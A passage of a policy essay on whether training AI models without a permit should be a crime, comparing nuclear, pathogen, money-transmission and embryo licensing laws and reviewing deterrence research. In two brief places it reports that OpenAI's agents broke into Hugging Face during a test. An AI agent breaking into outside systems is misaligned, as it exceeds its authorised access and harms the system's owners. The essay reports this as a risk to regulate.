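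One clause of the act would be a useful model for an AI permit law. It applies to directors, officers and employees of firms that build licensed nuclear facilities or supply their components. They commit a crime if they knowingly and wilfully break a rule or licence condition, but only if the breach significantly impairs a basic component or could have done so if undetected. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of $25,000 for each day of the breach. A similar clause for AI would cover an engineer who switched off the security system protecting a model's weights, but not one who let a training run go 1 per cent over its permitted size.

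According to OpenJurist's *Title 42*, the act also allows only the Attorney General to bring a case, and requires the Attorney General to tell the regulator about it first. If prosecutors similarly had to tell an AI agency first, the agency could warn them that a developer had misread an unclear rule.

### Dangerous pathogens

Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin, must register with the federal government. Anyone who knowingly possesses one without the required registration faces up to five years in prison, as PolicyRisk's *§175b Possession by Restricted Persons* explains. The maximum is 10 years for "restricted persons", who include fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes.

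Suppliers can be guilty even if they don't know that a recipient is unregistered. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a crime to transfer a listed pathogen to someone if the sender knows, or has "reasonable cause to believe", that the recipient is not registered. The same test for AI would cover a cloud company manager who rented out 50,000 chips despite obvious signs that the customer had no permit, even if the manager never asked about one.

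Sentences are longer when the purpose or the pathogen is more dangerous. Anyone, registered or not, who holds a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies faces up to 10 years in prison, and anyone who develops an agent for use as a weapon can receive life, according to PolicyRisk. The U.S. Code sets the same 25-year minimum for the smallpox virus as for an atomic weapon. Congress therefore treats a missing registration as a fairly modest felony and reserves its most severe penalties for weapons and one exceptionally dangerous virus.

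Listing the forbidden items seems to avoid the vagueness of a capability test, but the statute has to keep referring to the right list. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, Congress passed the offence in 2001, then in 2002 extended it to unregistered possession and changed which regulations it referred to. Officials later renumbered those regulations, and nobody updated the statute. In 2018, a federal judge in Georgia threw out a charge against William Gibbs for possessing ricin because the statute referred to the wrong section and no longer covered ricin. Congress corrected the reference in 2019.

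An AI law could fail in the same way if it defined its offence by citing a regulation that set a FLOP threshold, and the agency later moved that regulation. The mistake in the pathogen law went unnoticed for over a decade, partly because prosecutors rarely charged anyone with the offence. The best-known cases involve people who made or bought ricin, not professional laboratories.

### Money transmission

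Prosecutors charge unlicensed money transmission far more often. The statute, reproduced in TRAC's *Prohibition of unlicensed money transmitting businesses*, covers anyone who knowingly "conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" all or part of such a business. An AI law with this wording would cover the chief executive in the opening case and probably the head of research. It could also cover an investor who owned part of the company and knew what business it was in.

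There are three ways for a business to be unlicensed under this statute:

- it lacks a state licence in a state that makes this a crime
- it has not registered with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, known as FinCEN
- it moves money that the defendant knows came from a crime or is meant to support one

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency research and advocacy group, points out that a prosecutor relying on either of the first two apparently doesn't have to prove that the defendant knew about the licence or registration rule. For state licences, this is explicit in the statute. An earlier version covered only a business that was "intentionally operated" without a state licence, but Congress removed the intent requirement in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. A federal appeals court upheld the new version in *United States v. Talebnejad* (2006).

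According to the law review article *One-hour Money Laundering*, prosecutors seldom used the statute in its early years. It has since become a common charge against people who run cryptocurrency businesses. Charlie Shrem, who ran the bitcoin exchange BitInstant, was sentenced to two years in prison in 2014 after pleading guilty to helping an unlicensed business. TRAC counted 14 prosecutions and 20 convictions in fiscal 2026 through May. Some of those convictions would have come from cases begun in earlier years.

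An unclear duty can defeat a prosecution even when prosecutors have to prove little about the defendant's state of mind. In 2024, prosecutors in Indiana charged Maximiliano Pilipis with money laundering, on the theory that his cryptocurrency exchange should have registered between 2009 and 2013. The charges connected with unlicensed transmission never reached trial. Greenberg Traurig's *Charges Dropped Against Early Cryptocurrency Exchange Operator* notes that FinCEN issued its key guidance on the subject only in 2013. A developer who trained a model before an AI agency had explained how to count FLOP could similarly argue that the duty was unclear at the time.

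### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

Roman Storm's case is the closest existing parallel to prosecuting an engineer, because he wrote software and then kept it running without a licence.

In 2019, Storm and two co-founders launched Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. Users paid into a shared pool and later withdrew their money at a different address, which broke the visible link between deposit and withdrawal, according to Mondaq's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict*. Programs on the Ethereum blockchain moved the money automatically, and the founders never held it. Nobody could alter those programs after their launch.

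The founders still paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and ran a website that made it easier to use. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds* that they earned more than $12 million. It also says that over $1 billion in criminal money passed through the service, including hundreds of millions that North Korea's Lazarus Group had stolen from the Ronin network. Storm kept working on the service after the FBI had publicly blamed the group for that theft.

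Federal agents arrested Storm in August 2023. He faced three charges, for conspiring to launder money, to break sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The licensing charge originally relied on two theories, that the business had failed to register with FinCEN and that it had moved money Storm knew to be criminal. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in autumn 2024, as Raymond and Akbari (2025) recount in *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*.

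The government changed its policy in April 2025, when Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors not to charge "regulatory violations" such as unlicensed transmission in digital-asset cases. His memo, which Molly White quotes in her newsletter, made an exception for defendants who knew about the licensing rule and wilfully broke it. In effect, the Justice Department's policy restored a state-of-mind requirement that Congress had removed from the statute.

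On 15 May, the prosecutors dropped the theory that Storm had failed to register. According to L33tz, in *Tornado Cash*, their stated reason was narrower than the memo: an "abundance of caution" about how the money-laundering statute defines a financial institution. They also faced the problem that FinCEN, the agency that handles registration, might not have required Storm to register. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025) reports that FinCEN had told the Justice Department that a similar service, which also never held its users' money, was unlikely to count as a money transmitter under FinCEN's usual test.

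The theory about criminal money went to trial, and on 6 August 2025, after four weeks, the jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. It could not agree on the other two charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison each. The conviction was under the general conspiracy statute, according to Venable's *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment* (2025), and carries a maximum of five years.

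Storm asked Judge Failla to set the verdict aside. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, she asked the prosecutor whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said no, but when she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that it could be. "You were better off before you started talking," she replied, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Storm's lawyers relied on *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court had held the previous month that an internet provider isn't liable for customers' copyright infringement merely for knowing about it. The prosecutors answered that Storm had operated and updated the service and collected fees while knowing about the hackers.

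Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* adds that the two sides barely discussed unlicensed transmission, the crime the jury had convicted Storm of. The judge later moved the retrial on the two undecided charges from October 2026 to 26 April 2027. At that point she had still not ruled on his request for an acquittal, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*, so his conviction remained in doubt.

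The developers of Samourai Wallet, another mixing service, pleaded guilty to the same kind of conspiracy as Storm and received prison sentences of five and four years in November 2025. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer, in September 2026. In December, a different appeals court affirmed a Massachusetts bitcoin dealer's convictions for money laundering and unlicensed transmission, but cautioned prosecutors about witness testimony that had brought in unrelated crimes (Salvatore, 2026, *1st Circ. Backs Mass. Crypto Trader's Conviction*).

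The court where Storm was tried has been less willing to stretch older fraud laws. On 16 November 2026, one of its judges acquitted two brothers who had used a flaw in Ethereum software to take about $25 million from automated traders. She found that they had made no false statement, which wire fraud requires. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports her holding that frustrating the "spirit" of a system was not fraud. An AI developer whose conduct seems dangerous but fits no existing crime might benefit from similar reasoning.

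To convict Storm, the jury had to find that he had agreed to move money he knew was criminal. Despite its name, the charge did not depend on a missing licence. A crime consisting only of training without a permit would resemble the theory the prosecutors abandoned. His case therefore gives some support to punishing a developer who keeps a system running after learning what it does, but much less to punishing one whose only fault is a missing permit.

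### Embryo research in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence carries up to two years in prison. Keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, or placing a genetically edited one in a woman, carries up to 10 years because no licence can authorise either act.

Embryo editing itself can be lawful. In 2016, the regulator licensed Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos for research on their early development, but she could not implant them. Doing the same experiment without a licence would have been a crime.

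The act doesn't specify a mental element for these offences, but it protects junior staff better than most of the AI bills do. An employee accused of working without a licence has a defence if he acted under someone else's direction and reasonably believed that person had the necessary authority and that the work was licensed. The engineer in the previous section, who started a run after the compliance officer wrote that the permit had been granted, would probably qualify, though he would have to prove the defence himself. Someone covered by a licence also has a defence if she took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence.

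Each licence names a "person responsible", who must make sure that the staff are suitable and the laboratory follows the licence's conditions. A permit law could give the same duties to the person who signs for a large training run.

The British penalties also avoid the incentive not to apply that the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would create. Under that bill, an applicant could face far more prison time than someone who never applied. In the UK, lying in a licence application carries the same two-year maximum as working without a licence.

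Prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions and are extremely rare. In 2010, a London court gave suspended sentences to two men who had run a website that supplied sperm without a licence. Researchers' compliance over three decades is encouraging, but it can't be credited to the threat of prison alone, because a laboratory that lost its licence would also lose its funding and its legal supply of embryos.

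### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. He had used CRISPR to alter a gene called CCR5 in the embryos of couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to make the children resistant to infection. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child followed.

Chinese health rules from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged He with practising medicine illegally, because he and his two co-defendants were not qualified doctors. The court also found that they had forged ethical review documents. On 30 December 2019, it sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli received two years, and Qin Jinzhou received a suspended sentence of 18 months.

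The basic form of that offence carried a maximum sentence of three years. A longer sentence would have required proof of serious harm to a patient's health, which would have been difficult because nobody knew how the editing would affect the children.

The charge fitted the conduct poorly. A medical licence would not have changed the most alarming part of He's work, but it would have deprived the prosecutors of their main argument. China's legislature closed this gap in December 2020 by making it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. The law took effect in March 2021 and carries up to three years in prison in serious cases and three to seven in especially serious ones. It applies to doctors too, and no licence makes the act lawful.

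It punishes implanting an edited embryo and leaves editing in the laboratory to other rules. The equivalent for AI would be to punish a dangerous release and regulate training by milder means. This distinction works for embryos because an edited embryo in a dish can't affect the outside world. It would be harder to defend for AI, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

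He left prison in April 2022 and went back to research on gene editing. His case shows that when no law specifically covers a dangerous experiment, prosecutors may look for a general offence that fits well enough, and the legislature may write a specific one afterwards.

### Research on whether personal liability changes conduct

No good study has tested whether the threat of prison makes people obey any of these four licensing laws. The nearest evidence comes from banking, accounting and workplace safety, where the rules differ but managers are also held personally responsible for their decisions at work.

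*British banks.* Since March 2016, each senior manager at a UK bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can fine or ban a manager if something goes wrong in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In its December 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, reported that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and the survey had no comparison group. It also measured only opinions, so it didn't establish whether misconduct had fallen.

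The penalties have been financial. Regulators fined Jes Staley, then the head of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. TSB's former chief information officer paid £81,620 in 2023 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Taking a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. There are no known prosecutions for it, so we can learn little from it about the effect of threatening prison.

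*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) is a better-designed study, though it concerns money rather than prison. It examined New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New marriage laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws changed. Bankers who married after the change therefore had less to lose if their bank failed.

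The banks run by these better-protected men borrowed more relative to their capital, broke lending rules more often, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife had brought relatively more wealth to the marriage. The study found no sign that the lower liability increased investment in the surrounding counties, so personal risk seems to have restrained the bankers without obvious economic harm. However, men who married later may have differed from their older colleagues in other ways. A possible loss of household wealth is also much easier to weigh against profit than a small chance of prison.

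*Executive certification.* The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires top executives to certify their companies' accounts. Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 large bank holding companies that had to certify in the summer of 2002 and found that their share prices rose slightly more than expected. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied nearly 700 large companies of all kinds and found no significant reaction from investors. Both results can be right, because a bank's accounts are harder for outsiders to check, so investors may learn more from a signature. Neither study shows whether executives became more honest.

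Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined behaviour more directly, using the accounts of more than 8,000 companies from 1987 to 2005. Before the act, companies increasingly inflated their profits through accounting estimates, for example by assuming that fewer customers would default. After 2002 they did this less, but made more use of real business decisions to reach their profit targets, such as cutting research budgets or offering year-end discounts. These decisions can damage a company, but they don't require anyone to certify a false number.

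The study can't isolate the effect of certification, since the act also changed the rules for auditors and the Enron scandal had caused widespread alarm. It still suggests that an executive who faces prison for an unlicensed training run of 10^26 FLOP might instead order a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP that uses a more efficient method to produce an equally capable model.

*Workplace deaths.* Since January 2022, South Korean managers have faced at least a year in prison if a worker dies because they neglected their safety duties. For the first two years, the law applied only to businesses with 50 or more employees and to large construction projects, so smaller workplaces offer a rough comparison. The Ministry of Employment and Labor recorded these deaths:

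| Year | Workplaces covered from 2022 | Smaller workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 |
| 2022 | 256 | 388 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 |

Deaths fell by less than 2 per cent over two years in workplaces where managers faced prison, and by 19 per cent where they did not. These figures show no large, quick improvement from the law, but they don't show that it made large workplaces more dangerous either. A slump in construction reduced work on small building sites, one large accident can noticeably change the annual total, and courts convicted nobody under the law until April 2023.

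Personal penalties can also distort reporting. From 2004, China set each province a ceiling for accidental deaths, and officials whose province exceeded it risked losing a promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017) found that the reported totals fell just below the ceiling suspiciously often. Provinces that extended the incentives to city officials reported larger declines in deaths, so the programme may have both improved safety and encouraged false reports. A permit law that relied on a company's own FLOP count would encourage the same manipulation near the threshold.

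Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime, including safety and environmental offences. New laws and punishment on their own had little reliable effect. Regular inspections alongside advice to the industry looked more promising, and using several measures together had the clearest effect. The studies varied widely in method, and few tested prison sentences for individuals separately.

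Paternoster and Simpson (1996) asked 96 business students and executives how likely they would be to commit offences such as price-fixing and illegal pollution in invented situations. Threats of punishment mattered mainly to people with weak moral objections to the act and made little difference to those who already thought it wrong. Questionnaire answers may not match what people would do with a launch deadline and a bonus at stake. Still, the result suggests a problem for a new permit law, because few engineers will feel that training a model without a permit is wrong in itself.

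### Effects on lawful research

A licensing crime might also discourage the work it is meant to make safer. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after the American pathogen laws of 2001 and 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that needs no registration.

The number of papers and researchers in the field grew, but the study estimated that anthrax and Ebola research became two to five times as expensive per paper. It couldn't separate the effect of the threat of prosecution from the cost of guards, locks and inspections. Government funding also surged after the anthrax letters of 2001, and that money may have paid for work that led to fewer papers. The laws didn't stop the research, though. AI companies with budgets in the hundreds of millions could probably bear such costs more easily than university laboratories.

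### Features that carry over to AI training

The licensing crimes for reactors and pathogens cover a small number of identifiable places. About 230 American organisations are registered to hold the listed pathogens, so inspectors can visit them all. Money transmission is much harder to police, because anyone with a laptop can do it. Frontier training is more like reactors and pathogens, since a run like the one in the opening case needs 50,000 chips and $270 million. Regulators could identify and inspect nearly every company capable of one. Research on corporate crime suggests that this would do more than a prison term alone.

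The government also vets each person who will have access to a listed pathogen, not only their institution. An AI agency could do the same for the few people at each company who can start a very large training run. Those people would then find it hard to claim they had never heard of the permit rule.

A trained model is easier to move than a reactor or a vial. An employee can copy the weights onto portable drives, and whoever receives them can run or modify the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. A licence for the original training run doesn't control those copies. To control them, the offence has to cover possession or transfer, as the pathogen law does, and it may then reach hobbyists as well as companies.

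The definition of the dangerous act is also less settled for AI. Ebola virus will still be dangerous in 20 years, and physicists know which materials can sustain a chain reaction. A FLOP threshold is more like the 14-day limit on embryo research, which a government committee proposed in 1984. The committee chose a visible stage of the embryo's development, though many people disagree about whether that stage matters morally. Scientists accepted the limit largely because days are easy to count.

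Engineers can count FLOP as well, but a FLOP threshold would go out of date sooner than a limit on an embryo's age. Better training methods can give a model below the threshold the abilities of one above it, while no technique changes how old an embryo is. The agency would have to lower the threshold from time to time, and each change would make it a crime to start training runs that the old rule allowed without a permit. If the agency used a capability test instead, defendants would, like Storm, be arguing in court about whether the licensing law had ever applied to what they built.

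## The case for punishing people rather than companies, and the case against

People can go to prison for existing licensing crimes, while the AI laws in force mostly fine companies. By economists' test, a fine deters a company only if the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law.

### When a fine is too small

Suppose the company in the opening case would gain a hypothetical $5 billion by training without a permit, and the regulator has a hypothetical 50 per cent chance of penalising it. The fine would have to exceed $10 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. At $1 million a day, the rate in the 2024 Senate bill, the fine for 180 days would be $180 million. With a 50 per cent chance of being fined, the company's expected penalty is $90 million, less than 2 per cent of its gain.

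Higher daily penalties narrow the gap. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Penalties would reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Even at the higher rate, penalties would total only $3.6 billion over 180 days.

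Confiscating the model as well would help more, because the company would lose the whole $5 billion gain and the fine would only have to exceed $5 billion. Faster permits would help too, because the gain from breaking the law is only what the company could not have obtained legally. If the agency would have granted a permit after 60 days, and those 60 days are worth $300 million to the company, a fine of just over $600 million is enough.

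Fines don't work as a deterrent if the company can't pay them. Suppose it would have only $8 billion in assets, including its illegal gain. Bankruptcy limits its loss to $8 billion, so with a 50 per cent chance of being fined, it expects to lose $4 billion and still profits on average. Raising the maximum fine to $20 billion would make no difference.

The gap is much larger for catastrophic harm. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb, and in the worst case no one would survive to claim compensation.

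A penalty for training without a permit avoids that last problem, because the government can impose it before any harm occurs. But the government can impose a fine just as early. The economic case for prison therefore applies only when the largest fine the company can pay is still too small, or when the company can't control its own staff.

### Polinsky and Shavell on punishing employees

In *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) asked whether the state should punish employees for harm they cause when their company already pays for all of it.

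In their example, an employee's carelessness raises the yearly chance of a $500,000 accident from 1 to 4 per cent. Taking care costs him the equivalent of $2,000 and reduces the expected damage by $15,000, so he should take care. But the worst the company can do after an accident is withhold his pay of about $32,000. Taking care lowers his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to him, so he doesn't do it.

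Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000. He stands to lose about $133,000, and reducing that risk by three percentage points is worth $4,000 to him, so he takes care. The company has to pay him more for accepting the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 a year to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents to pay for. A company may therefore benefit when the state can fine its employees.

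Prison can help when an employee has too little money for a fine to influence him. But it is expensive, because the public pays for the prison and loses the prisoner's work. *Structure of Penalties* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) treats prison as a possible second-best option when a person's assets or a legal cap keep fines too low. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) surveys the usual advice in this field, which is to use fines as much as possible before turning to prison.

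If the state does punish employees, the 1993 paper would adjust what the company owes:

company's liability = harm − employee's fine + social cost of prison − cost of prison to the employee

Suppose the harm is $500 million and the employee pays a fine of $5 million. His prison term costs the public $4 million, and he would have paid $10 million to avoid it. The company should pay $489 million. It pays less than the full harm because it has already paid for the employee's risk through higher wages. This formula doesn't count the prisoner's own suffering as a social cost. If legislators do count it, the best prison term may be zero.

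Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for failing to meet a standard of care, but make the company pay even when nobody was careless. An employee who can avoid punishment by meeting the standard has a strong reason to meet it, and if everyone does, nobody goes to prison.

Their model is a better fit for an engineer who miscounts FLOP than for a chief executive who orders an unlawful run. It assumes that the company pays for all the harm and so wants its staff to be careful. But a company that expects to gain $5 billion from an unlawful run and pay $90 million for it wants its staff to break the law. Personal penalties then have to deter staff from doing what their employer wants, and the employer will look for ways to soften those penalties.

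### Prison, refusal and blame

A prison sentence is hard to soften because nobody else can serve it. It also punishes the person who made the decision, even if they have since left the company. If a case against a company takes four years, the chief executive may have sold her shares and left by the time the company pays its fine. The fine would then hurt whoever owns the company at that point, including people saving for pensions, and perhaps staff who lose their jobs.

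The right prison sentence can't be calculated as precisely as the right fine. If the chief executive owns 2 per cent of the company, her share of a $5 billion gain is $100 million. With a 20 per cent chance of conviction and a five-year sentence, her expected time in prison is one year. Many people would refuse to take that risk for $100 million, but a founder who believes her model will cure cancer might take it without any financial gain.

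The threat of prison also gives staff a reason to refuse an unlawful order. An engineer may find it easier to tell a manager "I could go to prison for this" than to say he disapproves. The manager can ask someone else, but each replacement runs the same risk. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues similarly that soldiers and civil servants have reason to resist abuses in government, because they have their own duty to obey the law and fewer legal protections than the president. AI systems would not fear prosecution, so if AI agents take over starting training runs, companies will lose this check unless the law requires a human to approve each large run.

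This argument works only if the law covers engineers. Press accounts suggest that the Sanders-Casar bill exempts ordinary staff. If so, they would not risk prison, but they would also lose their best excuse for refusing to train a model without a permit.

Some legal scholars think companies can deserve blame, just as people can. *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues that companies have identities of their own in the community and can express moral judgments, so the public can condemn a company separately from its owners, managers and employees. It also argues that civil damages don't carry the same condemnation. That is a good reason to convict the company too, but it doesn't excuse an executive who knowingly broke the law.

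### Indemnification and insurance

An individual who is fined may not have to pay the fine herself, because companies can indemnify their officers and staff, which means covering their legal costs or fines. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, allows a company to pay an officer's criminal fine if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. An executive who wilfully trained a model without a permit would be very unlikely to meet that test, but one convicted under strict liability might.

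Insurance for directors and officers typically covers the cost of defending a criminal charge, so an accused executive can hire excellent lawyers. This cover usually ends if a court makes a final finding of deliberate crime, and many policies exclude fines.

Polinsky and Shavell would allow both indemnification and insurance, as long as the employee and the company together owe an amount equal to the harm. The company then has no reason to arrange cover that makes its staff careless, because it pays for the resulting accidents. That condition fails in the $5 billion example, where the company owes far too little. A permit law with personal fines should therefore forbid the company to pay them, as the US law against bribing foreign officials already does.

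An employer can still get round the ban by raising salaries in advance. It can also offset the threat of prison by paying a large premium to whoever signs for the training run and promising to support their family. But the money doesn't shorten the sentence, so prison keeps more of its deterrent effect than a fine does.

Companies also try to use contracts to pass their civil liability to customers, which they couldn't do with a prison sentence. A model state bill by Tsalidis (2026) includes a finding that frontier developers routinely shift liability this way to businesses that build on their models, although those businesses have little ability to test the models.

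### Blame for the junior engineer

Opponents of personal liability worry that prosecutors will charge the employee most directly involved, such as the engineer who started the training run. The engineer's name is in the computer logs, while the chief executive may have given the order in a meeting that nobody recorded.

After a tram derailed near Croydon in south London in 2016, killing seven passengers, the safety regulator prosecuted the driver and two companies. Mondaq's *We need to talk about corporate criminal liability* recounts that the driver had entered a sharp turn at 73 kilometres an hour, where the limit was 20, and told police he had been disorientated. A jury acquitted him in 2023. The companies were fined £10 million and £4 million, and no senior manager stood trial.

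Drafters can answer this objection by limiting the crime to people with authority to stop the run. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, takes this approach in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. He would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties only in the most egregious cases. That rule would protect the engineer from prosecution, but he would again lose his legal reason to refuse.

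### Excessive caution near an unclear line

People who could go to prison may stay well within the law when they can't tell exactly what would break it. If a run could turn out 30 per cent larger than an engineer estimates, he has to plan for less than about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP to be sure of staying below 10^26. The company then gives up almost a quarter of the computation it could lawfully use. Polinsky and Shavell accept that when courts make mistakes, employees may take too much care or avoid useful activities altogether, and that those who dislike risk will overreact most.

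Under a permit rule, an engineer who is unsure about the threshold can have the company apply, and if the agency answers quickly, his caution results only in some paperwork. Under the Sanders-Casar ban on precursor traits, he can't ask permission, so the only safe course is to abandon the model. Schlangen's complaint in Reason that the bill outlaws systems for what they might do is therefore much stronger against the ban than against an ordinary permit rule.

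In *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, Mowshowitz guesses that nobody would really fear prison under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill unless they deserved it. That seems too optimistic, because the bill includes a crime of "using" a frontier model.

Some caution may also be justified. Losing a quarter of the lawful computation near the threshold is a modest sacrifice if an unlicensed run carries even a small risk of catastrophe, but a waste if that risk is negligible.

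### Loss of talent to other countries

An engineer with job offers in San Francisco and London may prefer the city where a mistake about a permit can't send him to prison. If enough researchers leave, the country with the strictest law could lose its AI industry and its influence over how AI is developed elsewhere.

Researchers who moved to avoid liability would not find it easy to continue the same work, because a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A law that covered only a few executives at each company would also give most researchers no reason to move. No study has measured how many people leave a field because of a licensing crime, although American research on listed pathogens kept growing after Congress made unregistered possession a felony.

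Governments can try to stop the technology from leaving with the people. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a US Senate bill, would prohibit exports of AI technology and intellectual property to China, starting 180 days after enactment, with criminal penalties for wilful violations. It would not stop researchers from taking their work to London. It might even make the problem worse by deterring foreign researchers from coming to a country where taking their own work home could be a crime.

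### Concealment of mistakes

Suppose an engineer discovers on the 60th day of a training run that a faulty meter has been recording only half the FLOPs, and that the run is already over the limit. Under a law that punishes only knowing violations, he has committed no crime so far, and he can stop the run and report the fault. His main worry is that the prosecutor may not believe he was unaware of it.

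Strict liability makes silence more attractive. If the sentence is a year and the agency has a 20 per cent chance of finding out, staying silent carries an expected sentence of about 10 weeks. Someone who reports is almost certain to be convicted, so he has a reason to report only if the law reduces the sentence for people who report to less than that. If he stays silent, the agency also loses the information it needs to warn other companies about the meter.

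Punishing only the company doesn't remove this incentive. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out that a company that monitors its staff may uncover offences that it then has to pay for. If the law gives it no credit for monitoring, it may do better to monitor less. They favour rules that reward companies for preventing, investigating and reporting misconduct.

The most severe company penalties may encourage concealment the most. Hamdani and Klement argue that the threat of destroying a professional firm can discourage its members from monitoring for misconduct. Someone who reports a colleague's breach could end his own job and everyone else's. The risk of concealment is therefore a reason for leniency towards those who report, whether the law punishes people or companies.

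### Prosecution by a hostile government

The critics' most troubling example is the export-control order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials acted after a report of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The Department of Defense had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer found it hard to tell whether the officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

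If training without a permit had been a crime for individuals, the same officials could have threatened Anthropic's executives with prison. They might not have needed to prosecute anyone, since few people would risk 20 years in prison to test whether a threat was serious. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model but approves a model from a competitor that his family has invested in.

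Criminal defendants have protections that a company facing an export order lacks, including a jury and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. But these help only at trial, and a jury can't easily correct an agency that unfairly refused the permit. Selective prosecution is also hard to establish as a defence. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants who want the government's files to support this defence to show that the government had not prosecuted similar people. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an executive may have nobody to compare herself with.

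The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override for any government action restricting a model. A permit law could add fixed criteria for granting permits. These safeguards would also help protect companies from unfair penalties, which matters because officials can harm a company without charging anyone, as they did with the Anthropic order.

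### Company incentives and individual fault

The pressure on a chief executive may matter more than who holds the job. If investors reward whichever company trains the largest model first, a board can replace an imprisoned chief executive with someone equally willing to take the risk. Green-Lowe made a similar point when he announced the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, saying that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully".

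*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) would make a company criminally liable if an AI system that it had developed and deployed, including for internal use, caused harm above a set threshold. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe models the proposal on a British offence that makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud.

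He made this choice even though, as a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that expose officers to up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death. For AI, he thinks convicting a company could allow a court to do things that damages can't, such as order it to withdraw a model or supervise a safety programme. Damages also require a victim who is willing to sue. He notes that Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI after the July attack but partnered with it to repair the damage.

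Slabe's approach suits accidents like that attack, in which prosecutors might find poor precautions but no individual who chose the result. An unlicensed training run, however, usually involves a person who made the decision, because somebody has to approve spending $270 million and reserve 50,000 chips. That person may have been under pressure from competitors, but the law punishes executives who fix prices under similar pressure.

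### Who holds which view

Campaigners for licensing or a ban differ over how much of the punishment should fall on individuals. Sanders and Casar want both prison for individuals and dissolution for companies. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a research group at the University of Cambridge, calls for a law against unlicensed training, with criminal liability when the model is very high-risk. It adds that the police or security services would need to be able to detect and investigate unlicensed training runs.

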